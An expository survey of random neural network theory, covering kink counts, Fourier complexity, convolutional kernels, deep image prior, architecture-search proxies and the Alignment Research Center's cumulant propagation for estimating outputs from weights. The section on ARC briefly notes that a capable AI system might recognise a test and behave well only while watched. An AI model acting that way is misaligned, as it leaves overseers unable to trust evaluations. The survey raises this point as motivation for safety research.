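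In the earlier experiments, Hanin and Rolnick counted pieces along lines through the origin and an MNIST image, with a bias variance of 10^−6, and found a constant very close to 1. By the same formula, adapted to 784 inputs, half of the third layer's kinks on such a line lie within about 0.03 of the origin, which is the blank image. A typical digit is about 9 away if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The count therefore describes the function very close to the blank image and gives little information about it near real digits.

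Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, start from finite networks because a limiting Gaussian process does not by itself control a finite network's zeros. Given the earlier layers, each pre-activation is Gaussian and linear between existing kinks, which yields an exact formula for its expected number of zero crossings. As the widths grow in proportion, this formula recovers the Cauchy density for general variances. A crossing can fail to produce a kink in the output only if all the neurons of some later layer are off, which has probability 2^−N for a layer of width N.

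Özkan and Hirsch also compared the formula with counts of crossings between pairs of held-out examples in a breast cancer dataset. The formula was accurate before training. After training, there were fewer crossings between examples of the same class and more between examples of different classes.

With more inputs, the pieces are regions of input space. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, also by Hanin and Rolnick (2019), bounds the average number of activation regions, which are regions where the same neurons are on throughout. A linear piece can contain several activation regions, but usually contains one. For n inputs and M neurons in total, the average number per unit volume is at most (TM)^n/n!, where T depends on the sizes of the gradients and biases. On two-dimensional slices of the MNIST input space, random networks had about M²/2 regions, as a network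 with one hidden layer would. Hanin and Rolnick expect depth to affect how much the number varies between networks, rather than its average.

### Frequency content

Counting kinks works only for activation functions made of linear pieces. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, used measures that apply to any activation function. They evaluated random networks with two inputs on a 64 × 64 grid and wrote the resulting image as a sum of waves. Their main measure of complexity is the average frequency of these waves, weighted by amplitude:

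$$C_{\text{Fourier}} = \frac{\sum_k |\tilde f(k)|\,\|k\|}{\sum_k |\tilde f(k)|}.$$

A second measure replaces the waves with Chebyshev polynomials and averages their order. A third rounds the outputs to ten levels and applies Lempel–Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely.

With ReLU, almost every random network had low complexity, regardless of depth and weight size. With GELU and similar activations, complexity also stayed low, rising only slightly in deeper networks and with larger weights. With tanh, Gaussian-shaped and sine activations, it rose steeply with depth and weight size, roughly as expected for networks moving into the chaotic phase. ReLU differs because larger weights mainly rescale its output.

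Width did not affect complexity. Skip connections lowered complexity for every activation function, and layer normalisation, which standardises the values across each layer, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying the outputs of two sets of neurons raised complexity even with ReLU. The weights and biases in these experiments came from uniform distributions, but Gaussian weights gave similar results.

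Teney and colleagues conclude that each architecture favours a characteristic level of complexity, which need not be low. As an example of high complexity, they built a network from sine waves of fixed frequencies with random amplitudes. Its random functions looked like white noise. The network could be trained but was useless in practice.

They also tested whether a trained network generalises better when the architecture's preferred complexity matches the task. The task was to add up a list of integers and decide whether the remainder after division by M was at most M/2, for M = 10, 7 and 4. With a smaller M, the label alternates more often as the sum increases. ReLU networks could fit the training data in all three versions but generalised only for M = 10. Some networks with other activations generalised in all three once their pre-activations were multiplied by a suitable constant, and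 the best constant was larger for smaller M. This supports the idea that a match helps, although the constant also rescales the gradients and so may affect training in other ways. Some activations failed whatever the constant, so the right complexity is not enough for generalisation.

### Boundaries and peaks on a sphere

If all inputs have the same length, they lie on a sphere, and the output of a very wide network is a Gaussian process whose covariance depends only on the angle between inputs. For such processes, mathematicians can often calculate the size of the boundary between positive and negative outputs.

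*Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues, 2025) divides activation functions into two classes according to how the kernel behaves for nearby inputs. Suppose that after one hidden layer the correlation of two nearby inputs falls from 1 in proportion to (1 − t)^β, where t is the cosine of the angle between them. If β < 1, the boundary is a fractal. On a d-dimensional sphere, its dimension after L hidden layers is d − β^L with positive probability, which approaches d as L grows. A step function has β = 1/2, so on an ordinary sphere (d = 2) the boundary has dimension 1.5 after one hidden layer, 1.75 after two and 1.875 after three.

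ReLU and tanh belong to the regular class, where the boundary has the usual dimension d − 1. On an ordinary sphere its expected length is

$$2\pi\,\chi_1^{L/2},$$

where χ₁ is the growth factor and the signal has already reached its steady size. At χ₁ = 1 this is the length of a great circle, which is also the boundary of a network with no hidden layers or biases. The expected length shrinks to zero with depth in the ordered phase and grows exponentially in the chaotic phase. At χ₁ = 1.10 and 50 layers it is about 11 great circles, the same factor by which the distance to the nearest different label fell in the earlier example.

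For ReLU under the He rule, the expected length of the boundary equals that of one great circle at any depth. This length is a mean over networks, so it is consistent with the finding that a deep ReLU network gives nearly every input the same label. After 100 layers the output is almost constant over the sphere, so in most networks it never crosses zero. In the few networks where the output is close to zero, small but rapid variations make the boundary very long, which keeps the mean from falling with depth.

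In *Critical Points of Random Neural Networks*, Di Lillo (2025) counts the peaks, valleys and saddle points of the random function. As the depth L grows, their expected number approaches a constant in the ordered phase, grows as L^(d/2) at the edge of chaos and grows as χ₁^(Ld/2) in the chaotic phase. On an ordinary sphere (d = 2), doubling the depth at the edge of chaos therefore doubles the expected number.

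The theorem requires a smoother kernel than ReLU's. In simulations of networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, the average number of local minima for ReLU rose from 3.1 on a map of 768 pixels to 93 on a map of about three million pixels. For tanh, it stayed between 1.5 and 1.7. Di Lillo conjectures that the ReLU process has infinitely many critical points. This could be true only of the infinite-width limit, since a finite network has finitely many linear pieces.

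Averages may also be a poor guide to how much networks differ from one another. Di Lillo, Maini and Marinucci (2026), in *Phase Transitions in the Fluctuations of Functionals of Random Neural Networks*, study quantities such as the share of the sphere where a suitably rescaled output exceeds a threshold. In very deep networks, such a quantity often does not follow a Gaussian distribution over random draws, and at or beyond the edge of chaos a Gaussian limit becomes harder to obtain as the input dimension rises.

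### What each measure detects and misses

| Measure | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Flips to the nearest different label | labels that a small, well-chosen change can alter | the simplicity of functions that depend on one bit |
| Random flips to a different label | how far a label persists in a typical direction | rare directions in which it changes sooner |
| Number of linear pieces | kinks in ReLU networks | how sharply the function bends at each kink |
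| Average frequency | oscillation, with any activation function | detail finer than the grid, and the mix of frequencies behind the average |
| Expected boundary length | how finely the labels divide the input space | the difference between a typical network and the mean |
| Expected number of critical points | peaks and valleys | their height |

A single measure of smoothness can mislead. For the function that copies one input bit, flipping that bit always changes the label, so every input is one flip away from an input with a different label, just as for parity. But flipping bits at random takes about n/2 flips on average to change the label of the copying function, and only one for parity.

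The number of linear pieces is a poor way to compare networks of different widths, because it grows in proportion to the width while the distribution over functions approaches a fixed limit. A random network with one input and a single layer of 1,000 neurons has about 1,000 kinks, but most are too slight to see on a graph. Average frequency does not have this problem, but it needs a grid that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. At 64 points per dimension, ten dimensions would require about 10^18 evaluations. The flip-based measures remain practical for hundreds of dimensions because a search can follow the most promising flips without evaluating the network at every possible input.

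## Repeating the analysis for convolutional networks

The prior over functions of a fully connected network does not depend on how its inputs are arranged, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would leave it unchanged. Convolutional networks, the usual choice for image recognition in the 2010s, are built on the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears.

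Each neuron in a convolutional layer receives input from a small patch of the previous layer, such as 3 × 3 pixels. The weights for one patch form a filter, and the network applies the same filter at every position, which is called weight sharing. The resulting grid of pre-activations is a channel. A layer has many channels, each with its own filter, and each filter is applied to all the channels of the previous layer. To compute class scores, the network can flatten the last layer's channels, giving every position its own output weights, or first average each channel over all positions, which is called global average pooling, or pooling for short.

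The number of channels plays the role of width, so in this section N is the number of channels in a hidden layer. Different channels have independent filters, so adding channels supplies the independent terms that the central limit theorem requires. Adding positions does not, because all positions in a channel share one filter.

### The kernel over pairs of positions

Two groups derived the kernel at about the same time: Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, and Garriga-Alonso, Rasmussen and Aitchison (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Networks as shallow Gaussian Processes*. The derivation is easiest with one spatial dimension and d positions in a ring, so that every position has neighbours on both sides. With a filter of 2k + 1 positions, the pre-activation of channel i at position α is

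$$z_{i,\alpha}^{(\ell+1)}(x) = b_i^{(\ell+1)} + \sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{\beta=-k}^{k} W_{ij,\beta}^{(\ell+1)}\,\phi\big(z_{j,\alpha+\beta}^{(\ell)}(x)\big).$$

The neuron has N(2k + 1) inputs, so each weight has variance σ_w²/(N(2k + 1)). Now multiply the pre-activation at position α for input x by the one at position α′ for input x′, and average over the weights. As in the fully connected case, only products of a weight with itself remain, and these have the same offset β in both factors. In the limit of many channels,

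$$K^{(\ell+1)}_{\alpha,\alpha'}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2k+1}\sum_{\beta=-k}^{k}\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u_\beta)\,\phi(v_\beta)\big].$$

Here u_β and v_β are jointly Gaussian, with variances and covariance taken from K^(ℓ) at position α + β of x and position α′ + β of x′. Each layer applies the fully connected formula to every pair of positions, then averages the results over the pairs reached by shifting both positions by the same filter offset. For images, β ranges over a square of offsets.

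Novak and colleagues proved that the network converges to this Gaussian process as the number of channels in every hidden layer goes to infinity simultaneously. Their proof lets the derivative of the activation function grow at most exponentially, which is a weaker condition than the linear bound in the theorem for fully connected networks.

The output layer turns a kernel over positions into a kernel over images. Write E_{α,α′} for the expectation of φ(u)φ(v) at positions α and α′ of the last hidden layer. Flattening and pooling give

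$$K_{\text{flat}} = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{d}\sum_{\alpha}E_{\alpha,\alpha}, \qquad K_{\text{pool}} = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{d^2}\sum_{\alpha,\alpha'}E_{\alpha,\alpha'}.$$

### How weight sharing drops out

The flattened kernel uses only covariances between the same position in the two images. These depend only on same-position covariances in the previous layer, because the recursion shifts both positions by the same amount. Weight sharing changes only covariances between different positions, so it does not affect the flattened kernel.

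Novak and colleagues concluded that, without pooling, a convolutional network has the same infinite-channel limit as a locally connected network, which has the same patches but filters drawn independently for each position. The limit keeps the preference for local patterns but loses the benefit of treating a pattern the same way wherever it appears. If the positions form a ring, shifting both images by the same amount leaves the covariance between the network's outputs for them unchanged, but shifting only one image generally changes it.

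The result also means that the kernel takes little computation. For 32 × 32 pixel images, each pair of images needs 1,024 covariances per layer instead of about a million. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues estimate that a pair takes about as much computation as one forward pass through a network with a single filter per layer.

A four-pixel example shows both the loss and its repair. The filter has weights a, b and c for the left neighbour, the pixel itself and the right neighbour. Image x has a 1 in its first pixel and 0 elsewhere, and image x′ is x shifted by two places, so its 1 is in the third pixel.

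| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation for x | b | a | 0 | c |
| Pre-activation for x′ | 0 | c | b | a |

With one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, the He variance and no biases, a, b and c each have variance 2/3. Flattening compares the two rows column by column. Only columns 2 and 4 have two nonzero entries. The two entries are independent, so each of these columns contributes E[ReLU(a)ReLU(c)] = (2/3)/(2π) ≈ 0.106. Comparing x with itself gives three contributions of 1/3, which is half the variance of a weight. The correlation between the outputs is therefore 2 × 0.106/(3 × 1/3) ≈ 0.21.

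If every position had its own filter, column 2 would hold the a and c of one filter and column 4 those of another. The expectations and the correlation would be the same. Sharing a filter makes the columns depend on each other within one channel, but averaging over many channels leaves only the expectations.

With shared weights, both rows contain the same four numbers. Pooling adds up each row before the comparison, so every random network of this kind gives x and x′ exactly the same output. Without sharing, the rows contain different random numbers and the correlation is only 0.58. That increase comes from the positive mean of ReLU outputs, not from detecting the shifted pattern.

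| One-hidden-layer network | Output correlation of x and x′ | Chance of the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Convolutional, flattened, shared or separate filters | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Pooled, separate filters | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Pooled, shared filters | 1 | 1 |

Exact invariance depends on the ring. In a real image, a shift moves some pixels off the edge.

The pooled kernel needs the covariances of all pairs of positions, a million entries for each pair of images. Novak and colleagues avoided computing these by estimating the kernel from M random networks with N channels each, averaging the products of their activations. The variance of the estimate falls as 1/(MN), so many narrow networks work about as well as a few wide ones, apart from a small bias. The estimated kernel matrix becomes numerically unstable when the number of averaged products is close to its rank,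 and accuracy dropped sharply there in their tests.

### Kernels against trained networks on CIFAR-10

Novak and colleagues used the kernels for exact Bayesian prediction, treating class labels as numbers, and compared the test errors with those of finite networks trained by SGD. For each type of model, they report the version that did best on validation data.

| Architecture | Kernel | Trained network that fits all training data | Trained network without that condition |
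|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 41.06% | 45.52% | 44.73% |
| Convolutional, flattened | 32.86% | 24.76% | 17.64% |
| Convolutional, pooled | 22.57% | 14.85% | 15.65% |

Local patches lower the kernel's error by 8 percentage points, and pooling lowers it by another 10. Pooling should help if translation invariance matters for photographs. Computing the pooled kernel on the full dataset required too much computation in 2018, so the figure of 22.57% dates from 2020, when the researchers had faster software. They evaluated only one pooled kernel, so a better one may have existed.

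The kernel is more accurate than trained networks when both are fully connected, but clearly less accurate when both are convolutional. Much of the convolutional gap depends on how the finite network is trained. Flattened networks trained to a perfect fit with a small learning rate had an error of 33.31%, about the same as the kernel. Reaching 24.76% required ReLU and a large learning rate. Locally connected networks showed no such advantage over their kernel, which led Novak and colleagues to conjecture that weight sharing helps finite networks trained with SGD, although it cannot help in the Bayesian limit. They did not separate the effect of SGD from that of finite width.

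*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, 2019) extended the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks trained by gradient descent, to convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional tangent kernel was 10 percentage points more accurate than the Bayesian kernels Novak and colleagues had published by then, and 6 points less accurate than the corresponding finite network without batch normalisation. Pooling later improved the Bayesian kernel by about 10 points too, so the comparison with Novak's kernels does not show that the tangent kernel is better.

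On the handwritten digits of MNIST, fully connected kernels already had such low error that convolutional kernels could improve on them only slightly. Novak and colleagues reached an error of 1.22% with a fully connected kernel and 0.88% with a convolutional one. The best kernel of Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, for a 32-layer convolutional network with skip connections, had an error of 0.84%.

### Signals that vary across space

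In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) followed the kernel recursion through many layers and showed that convolutional networks have the same ordered and chaotic phases as fully connected ones, with the same boundary at χ₁ = 1. A convolutional layer averages the covariance over shifted pairs of positions. This averaging doesn't change a covariance that is the same for all pairs, so the fixed points are the same as in fully connected networks. In the ordered phase, all pixels approach the same value and gradients vanish, while in the chaotic phase, pixels become decorrelated and gradients explode.

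The new feature is that different spatial patterns approach the fixed point at different rates. Suppose the covariance of a pair of positions deviates slightly from its limit, by an amount that varies as the pair moves around the ring. Any such variation is a sum of waves. A layer with a filter of three positions multiplies a wave that has m cycles around the ring by the fully connected factor f′(c*), the slope of the correlation map at its fixed point, and by

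$$\lambda_m = \frac{1 + 2\cos(2\pi m/d)}{3}.$$

The uniform pattern, m = 0, has λ = 1 and behaves exactly as in a fully connected network. Every other pattern decays exponentially, even at the edge of chaos. On a ring of eight positions, λ₁ is 0.80, which gives a depth scale of 4.6 layers, and λ₂ is 1/3, which gives 0.9 layers. After 50 layers, even the slowest-decaying of these patterns has shrunk by a factor of about 50,000. Only an average over all positions remains, which contains no information about where in the image two inputs differ.

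This fits what Xiao and colleagues saw when they trained very deep tanh networks on CIFAR-10. With orthogonal filters at the edge of chaos, even networks with thousands of layers fitted the training data perfectly, but test accuracy fell as depth grew. It was about 70% at 2,048 layers and barely better than a fully connected network's at 8,192. With Gaussian weights, test accuracy was already below 70% at 259 layers.

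To fix this, Xiao and colleagues let the weight variance differ across the filter. λ_m is then the Fourier transform of v, where v_β is the fraction of the variance at offset β. It equals 1 for every wave only if all the variance is at a single offset, so they put it all at the centre. At initialisation, each pixel then passes through the layers without mixing with its neighbours, and training can build up the other weights from zero. In the delta-orthogonal initialisation, the centre of the filter is also a random orthogonal matrix acting on the channels, which brings the network close to dynamical isometry (all singular values of its input–output Jacobian close to 1).

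With this initialisation, plain tanh networks of 10,000 layers reached test accuracies of 99% on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10 without skip connections, normalisation or a learning-rate schedule. They learned in about as many epochs as networks of 1,250 layers. Their depth was 78 times their number of channels, far beyond the ratios at which the Gaussian networks in the finite-width section trained well. In a separate comparison on MNIST at 4,000 layers, an orthogonal network reached 95% accuracy after 10,000 steps, while a critically initialised Gaussian network with the same weight variance was still below 60% after 90,000.

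Xiao and colleagues found that test accuracy stopped improving after tens or hundreds of layers. The deepest networks had to shrink the images early to save computation. A 50-layer network that kept them at full resolution reached 89.90% on CIFAR-10.

On MNIST, with depths from 10 to 600 layers, convolutional networks again trained up to a depth of about six times the depth scale of the uniform pattern. The kernels are sensitive to the same settings. Novak and colleagues found that, with erf as the activation function, good validation accuracy became confined to variances near the edge of chaos as depth increased.

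### Restoring images with an untrained network

Convolutional networks can repair damaged photographs without any training set. In *Deep Image Prior* (2017), Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky feed a fixed array of random noise, z, into a randomly initialised network and adjust the weights θ until the output resembles the damaged image x₀:

$$\min_\theta\; \|f_\theta(z) - x_0\|^2 .$$

To fill in missing pixels, they count only the known pixels in the error. To enlarge an image, they shrink the output before comparing it with x₀.

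The default network in "Deep Image Prior" has two million parameters and can eventually reproduce nearly any image, including its noise. But gradient descent fitted a natural photograph much faster than white noise or the same photograph with its pixels shuffled. Stopping early therefore recovers most of the image before the noise appears. In one example, a heavily compressed picture looked clean after 2,400 steps, but the compression artefacts had returned by step 50,000.

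The table gives average peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels. An increase of 3 decibels halves the mean squared error.

| Task | Deep image prior | Rival without a training set | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing noise | 31.00 | 31.42 (CMB3D) | – |
| Fourfold enlargement, five images | 29.90 | 28.43 (bicubic) | 32.10 |
| Fourfold enlargement, 14 images | 27.00 | 26.05 (bicubic) | 28.53 |
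| Filling in half the pixels | 33.48 | 31.19 (sparse coding) | – |

The denoising figure is an average over two runs and the last iterations of each. A single run without averaging scored 29.22. The method can continue textures into a gap but cannot supply a missing face, because the architecture contains no information about faces. According to the survey *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022), later untrained networks gave better image quality in accelerated magnetic resonance imaging than sparsity-based methods.

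These results could be due to the distribution of images that random weights produce, the path that gradient descent takes from there, or both. Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues isolated the first cause in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior* (2019), treating the positions within one image as the inputs of a random function. As the number of channels grows, the network's output for a white-noise input approaches a stationary Gaussian process, in which the covariance of two pixels depends only on the offset between them.

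For a stationary signal, averaging correlations over shifted pairs of pixels leaves them unchanged, so each convolutional layer applies the fully connected correlation formula to every offset separately. White noise has correlation 0 at all nonzero offsets, and each ReLU layer raises all these correlations equally, whether the pixels are adjacent or far apart. Plain convolutions on white noise therefore produce a brightness shared by all pixels plus independent noise, without the smoothness of a photograph. Cheng and colleagues found smooth outputs in networks whose input was already smooth and in those with upsampling layers, which enlarge a coarse grid by interpolation and so make neighbouring pixels more correlated than distant ones.

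They then filled in missing pixels of a 64 × 64 image with the exact Gaussian process. As the number of channels rose from 16 to 512, the quality of the network's restorations approached that of the process, and about 256 channels were enough. So for a small network, the prior accounts for most of the effect. It was still unknown whether the match holds for deeper networks. The exact calculation is impractical for larger images, because a 500 × 500 image needs 233 GB of memory.

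The Bayesian view also removes the need to stop early. Cheng and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every gradient step, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. This draws approximate samples from the posterior distribution instead of searching for the best fit. Averaging the samples gave 30.81 decibels for denoising, against 30.33 for the best variant of SGD, and 34.51 against 33.77 for filling in missing pixels. The researchers chose the stopping time for SGD using the clean images, which gave SGD an advantage.

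### Ranking architectures without training them

If a network's initial state gives some indication of how well its architecture suits images, it might help researchers choose between architectures. Neural architecture search automates that choice, but training every candidate takes a lot of compute. Researchers have therefore proposed many scores, known as zero-cost proxies, that require only one or a few passes through an untrained network.

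These scores are easy to test on benchmarks such as NAS-Bench-201, which lists 15,625 small convolutional networks, one for each way of assigning five operations to six connections, with their accuracies after training. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the score ranks the networks in the same order as their accuracy and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. *ZAPS* (Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun, 2026) reports correlations between −0.27 and 0.78 for 13 scores on CIFAR-10. One of the 13 is the number of parameters, which ranks the networks in almost the same order as the number of arithmetic operations does (correlation 0.996).

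Larger networks are often more accurate, so a useful score has to predict accuracy better than the parameter count does. *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 scores on up to four benchmarks. In the selection below, NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201 vary the operations and wiring, TransNAS covers several vision tasks, and the last benchmark varies only the number of channels.

| Score | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-101 | TransNAS | Channels only |
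|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Synflow | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| NASWOT | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| TE-NAS | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| ZiCo | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| AZ-NAS | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| CoRA, untrained | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| CoRA, with brief training | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

NASWOT records which ReLU neurons are on for each image in a batch and measures how much these patterns differ. TE-NAS uses the number of linear regions and the neural tangent kernel, so it is the closest of these scores to the quantities in the earlier sections. However, it ranks networks worse than parameter count does on all four benchmarks. Synflow is largely a smooth version of parameter count, according to earlier work that Yang and colleagues cite. ZiCo measures the stability of gradients, and AZ-NAS combines four scores.

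Yang and colleagues conclude that no single score reliably beats parameter count everywhere. In their own figures, however, ZiCo beats it on all four benchmarks, though by just 0.02 where only the number of channels varies. CoRA is their own method, so they have an interest in the outcome, but they re-ran most of its rivals under one protocol. The TransNAS results are the least reliable because several come from an older collection. When Yang and colleagues recomputed the scores on a single TransNAS task, untrained CoRA still led with 0.69, against 0.63 for AZ-NAS and 0.46 for parameter count.

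A high rank correlation does not guarantee a good choice of network, since much of it can come from separating poor networks from average ones. For CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, AZ-NAS has a rank correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.73 for parameter count. But the networks that AZ-NAS selected from random samples of 3,000 had an average accuracy of 69.99%, while those with the most parameters averaged 70.73%. The best available networks reached 73.37%.

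Training a few of the candidates improves the selection considerably. The method in the last row of the table adds a stage that trains about 6% of them for about 15% of the normal schedule, using roughly 1% of the compute needed to train them all, and corrects the ranking from their learning curves. The networks it selected for CIFAR-100 averaged 73.32% accuracy. Touayouch and colleagues also combine scores with training results, giving both to a predictor along with a description of each network's wiring. After training 200 of the 15,625 networks, their search had found 52% of the best 100 for CIFAR-10.

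The gap between initial scores and early training was widest outside image recognition. On a benchmark of recurrent language networks, the rank correlation was only 0.27 for CoRA computed before training, compared with about 0.92 for validation loss after eight epochs.

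## Estimating what one given random network does from its weights

The kernel, the phases and the prior over functions describe random networks as a population. For a single network with known weights, the average output over random inputs is called a quenched average. Wu and colleagues compute this average from the weights alone, without running the network on sampled inputs.

### Why avoid sampling

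Wu and most of the other researchers on this problem work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety. ARC wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, but such behaviour may be too rare to show up in samples. A highly capable system may also recognise a test and behave well in it, as ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* points out.

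The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how knowing a system's structure could help estimate the probability of a rare event. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10^−18. Measuring this directly would take about 10^18 samples, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

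ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it is deduced from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. The term has no formal definition. Suppose a rough argument gives an average of 0 for a function of n bits, but the function returns 1 on the first 100 inputs tried. Sampling would put the average at 1, while a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2^n unless someone gave a reason for the pattern to continue.

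Random networks are the starting point because every trained network begins as one. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the plan to a proof by induction, with initialisation as the base case and each training step as an inductive step.

### The task

Wu and colleagues use ReLU networks without biases, with N inputs, N outputs and L hidden layers of width N. Every weight has variance 2/N, and the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. Averaging the outputs of M runs gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/M, so reaching an error of ε² takes about 1/ε² runs. Each run takes about N² operations per layer, so the total number of operations is of order N²/ε² at fixed depth.

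With one hidden layer, each pre-activation is exactly Gaussian over the inputs, and the first section gives the exact answer as a sum. A second-layer neuron receives many rectified values that depend on one another, so its pre-activation is only approximately Gaussian and its mean is no longer zero. Cumulant propagation tracks this distribution from layer to layer.

### Cumulants and the weight matrix

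The cumulants κ of a set of random variables are defined through their average products:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_{i_1}\cdots X_{i_k}] = \sum_{\pi}\prod_{S\in\pi}\kappa[X_{i_s}: s\in S],$$

where π runs over all the ways to divide the k factors into groups. For one variable this gives the mean. For two, E[X_iX_j] = κ[X_i]κ[X_j] + κ[X_i, X_j], so the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure departures from one.

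A weight matrix transforms cumulants exactly. If Z = WX, then

$$\kappa[Z_i,Z_j,Z_k] = \sum_{a,b,c} W_{ia}W_{jb}W_{kc}\,\kappa[X_a,X_b,X_c],$$

and the same pattern holds at every order. Because each Z_i adds up many terms, the central limit theorem pushes the distribution back towards a Gaussian, and the higher cumulants are small in a wide network.

### Hermite expansions and the activation function

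The activation function is harder to handle because it mixes cumulants of different orders. Wu and colleagues expand it in Hermite polynomials, which are 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. These are orthogonal under the standard Gaussian distribution, meaning that the product of any two different ones averages to zero. For a pre-activation with mean μ and variance σ²,

$$\phi(z) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{c_k}{k!}\,\sigma^k\,\mathrm{He}_k\!\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad c_k = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi^{(k)}(Y)\big],\quad Y\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2).$$

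The coefficient c₀ is the average activation, and c₁ is the average slope. If two pre-activations are jointly Gaussian, the covariance of their activations is

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\phi(Z_i),\phi(Z_j)] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k!}\,c_k^{(i)}c_k^{(j)}\,\mathrm{Cov}[Z_i,Z_j]^k .$$

For two ReLU neurons with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance C, the series begins C/4 + C²/(4π). In a wide layer of N neurons, the covariances between different neurons are of order 1/√N. At N = 256, a typical covariance is 1/16, which makes the second term 2% of the first. Keeping only the first term is therefore accurate, and more so at larger widths.

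The shortened series fails when the same neuron appears twice. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, so C = 1 at any width. The first term gives 0.25, but the true variance of the activation is 0.34. The mean of a ReLU depends on the variance of its input, so this error would shift the means in the next layer at any width. Wu and colleagues therefore compute variances from exact one-dimensional integrals and use the shortened series only for pairs of different neurons. At higher orders, they treat every cumulant with a repeated neuron in a similar way. When they removed these corrections, the error stopped falling with width.

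### The procedure with covariances

The version that tracks means and covariances works as follows:

1. Start with the input's mean vector, μ = 0, and covariance matrix, Σ = I.
2. At each weight matrix, replace μ with Wμ and Σ with WΣWᵀ.
3. At each neuron, treat the pre-activation as Gaussian with mean μ_i and variance Σ_ii. Compute the mean and variance of the activation and the average slope c_i. For ReLU, c_i is the probability that the neuron is on.
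4. For each pair of different neurons, multiply Σ_ij by c_i c_j. Put the means and variances from step 3 into μ and the diagonal of Σ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every hidden layer, apply the last weight matrix and return μ.

Higher-order versions add third and fourth cumulants and use more terms in the activation step. The table shows the highest order K, how the mean squared error falls with width, and the leading term in the number of operations for a ReLU network.

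| K | What the method tracks | Error | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | means and one average variance | 1/N | 4N²L |
| 2 | means and all covariances | 1/N² | 7N³L |
| 3 | third-order cumulants as well | 1/N³ | 30N³L² |
| 4 | fourth-order cumulants as well | 1/N⁴ | 24N⁴L² |

The compute figures for K = 3 and 4 assume a factorised form of the largest array of cumulants, which reduces the compute by a factor of N. To reach an error of ε², one picks the smallest K for which 1/N^K is at most ε². Then N^(K−1) is less than 1/ε², so compute of order N^K is at most of order N/ε². Sampling takes compute of order N²/ε², which is N times that bound.

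Wu and colleagues proved this for polynomial activation functions, a fixed depth and ε² no larger than order 1/N². For looser error targets, they proved only that the method matches sampling. They tested ReLU networks by experiment and expect the proof to extend to them.

### Tests at width 256

The main tests used ReLU networks of width 256, with five random seeds. Wu and colleagues obtained the true averages by running each network on about 17 billion inputs. With four hidden layers, their best versions beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth of the operations for the same error. With two hidden layers, they needed around a thousandth of the operations. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on plain sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. GELU and tanh networks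 gave similar results to ReLU.

For rare events, the researchers replaced the last activation with a threshold that outputs 1 when the pre-activation exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. With compute comparable to drawing 5,695 samples, the third-order method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities near 2 × 10^−6. At that probability, 5,695 samples would contain no event about 99% of the time. The method was more accurate than every alternative until the probability fell to about 2 × 10^−8, below which no method did much better than guessing zero.

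One of the alternatives used samples to estimate the mean and variance of each pre-activation, then computed the probability from a Gaussian tail. Adding a third cumulant, also estimated from samples, made this more accurate, so the third cumulant matters for rare events. Cumulant propagation, which computes the third cumulant from the weights instead, was more accurate still.

### Depth, running time and training

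The error of cumulant propagation grows with depth, unlike that of sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that cumulant propagation's error relative to the output's variance is at most of order (L/N)^K, and their measurements roughly fit this. At width 256 with eight hidden layers, the fourth-order method was already worse than sampling. In narrow networks, raising K can increase the error.

The savings are measured in operations, not running time. On graphics processors, the method was still faster than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, but often slower for deeper ones. Wu and colleagues attribute much of this to unoptimised code, in which a small share of the operations takes most of the time.

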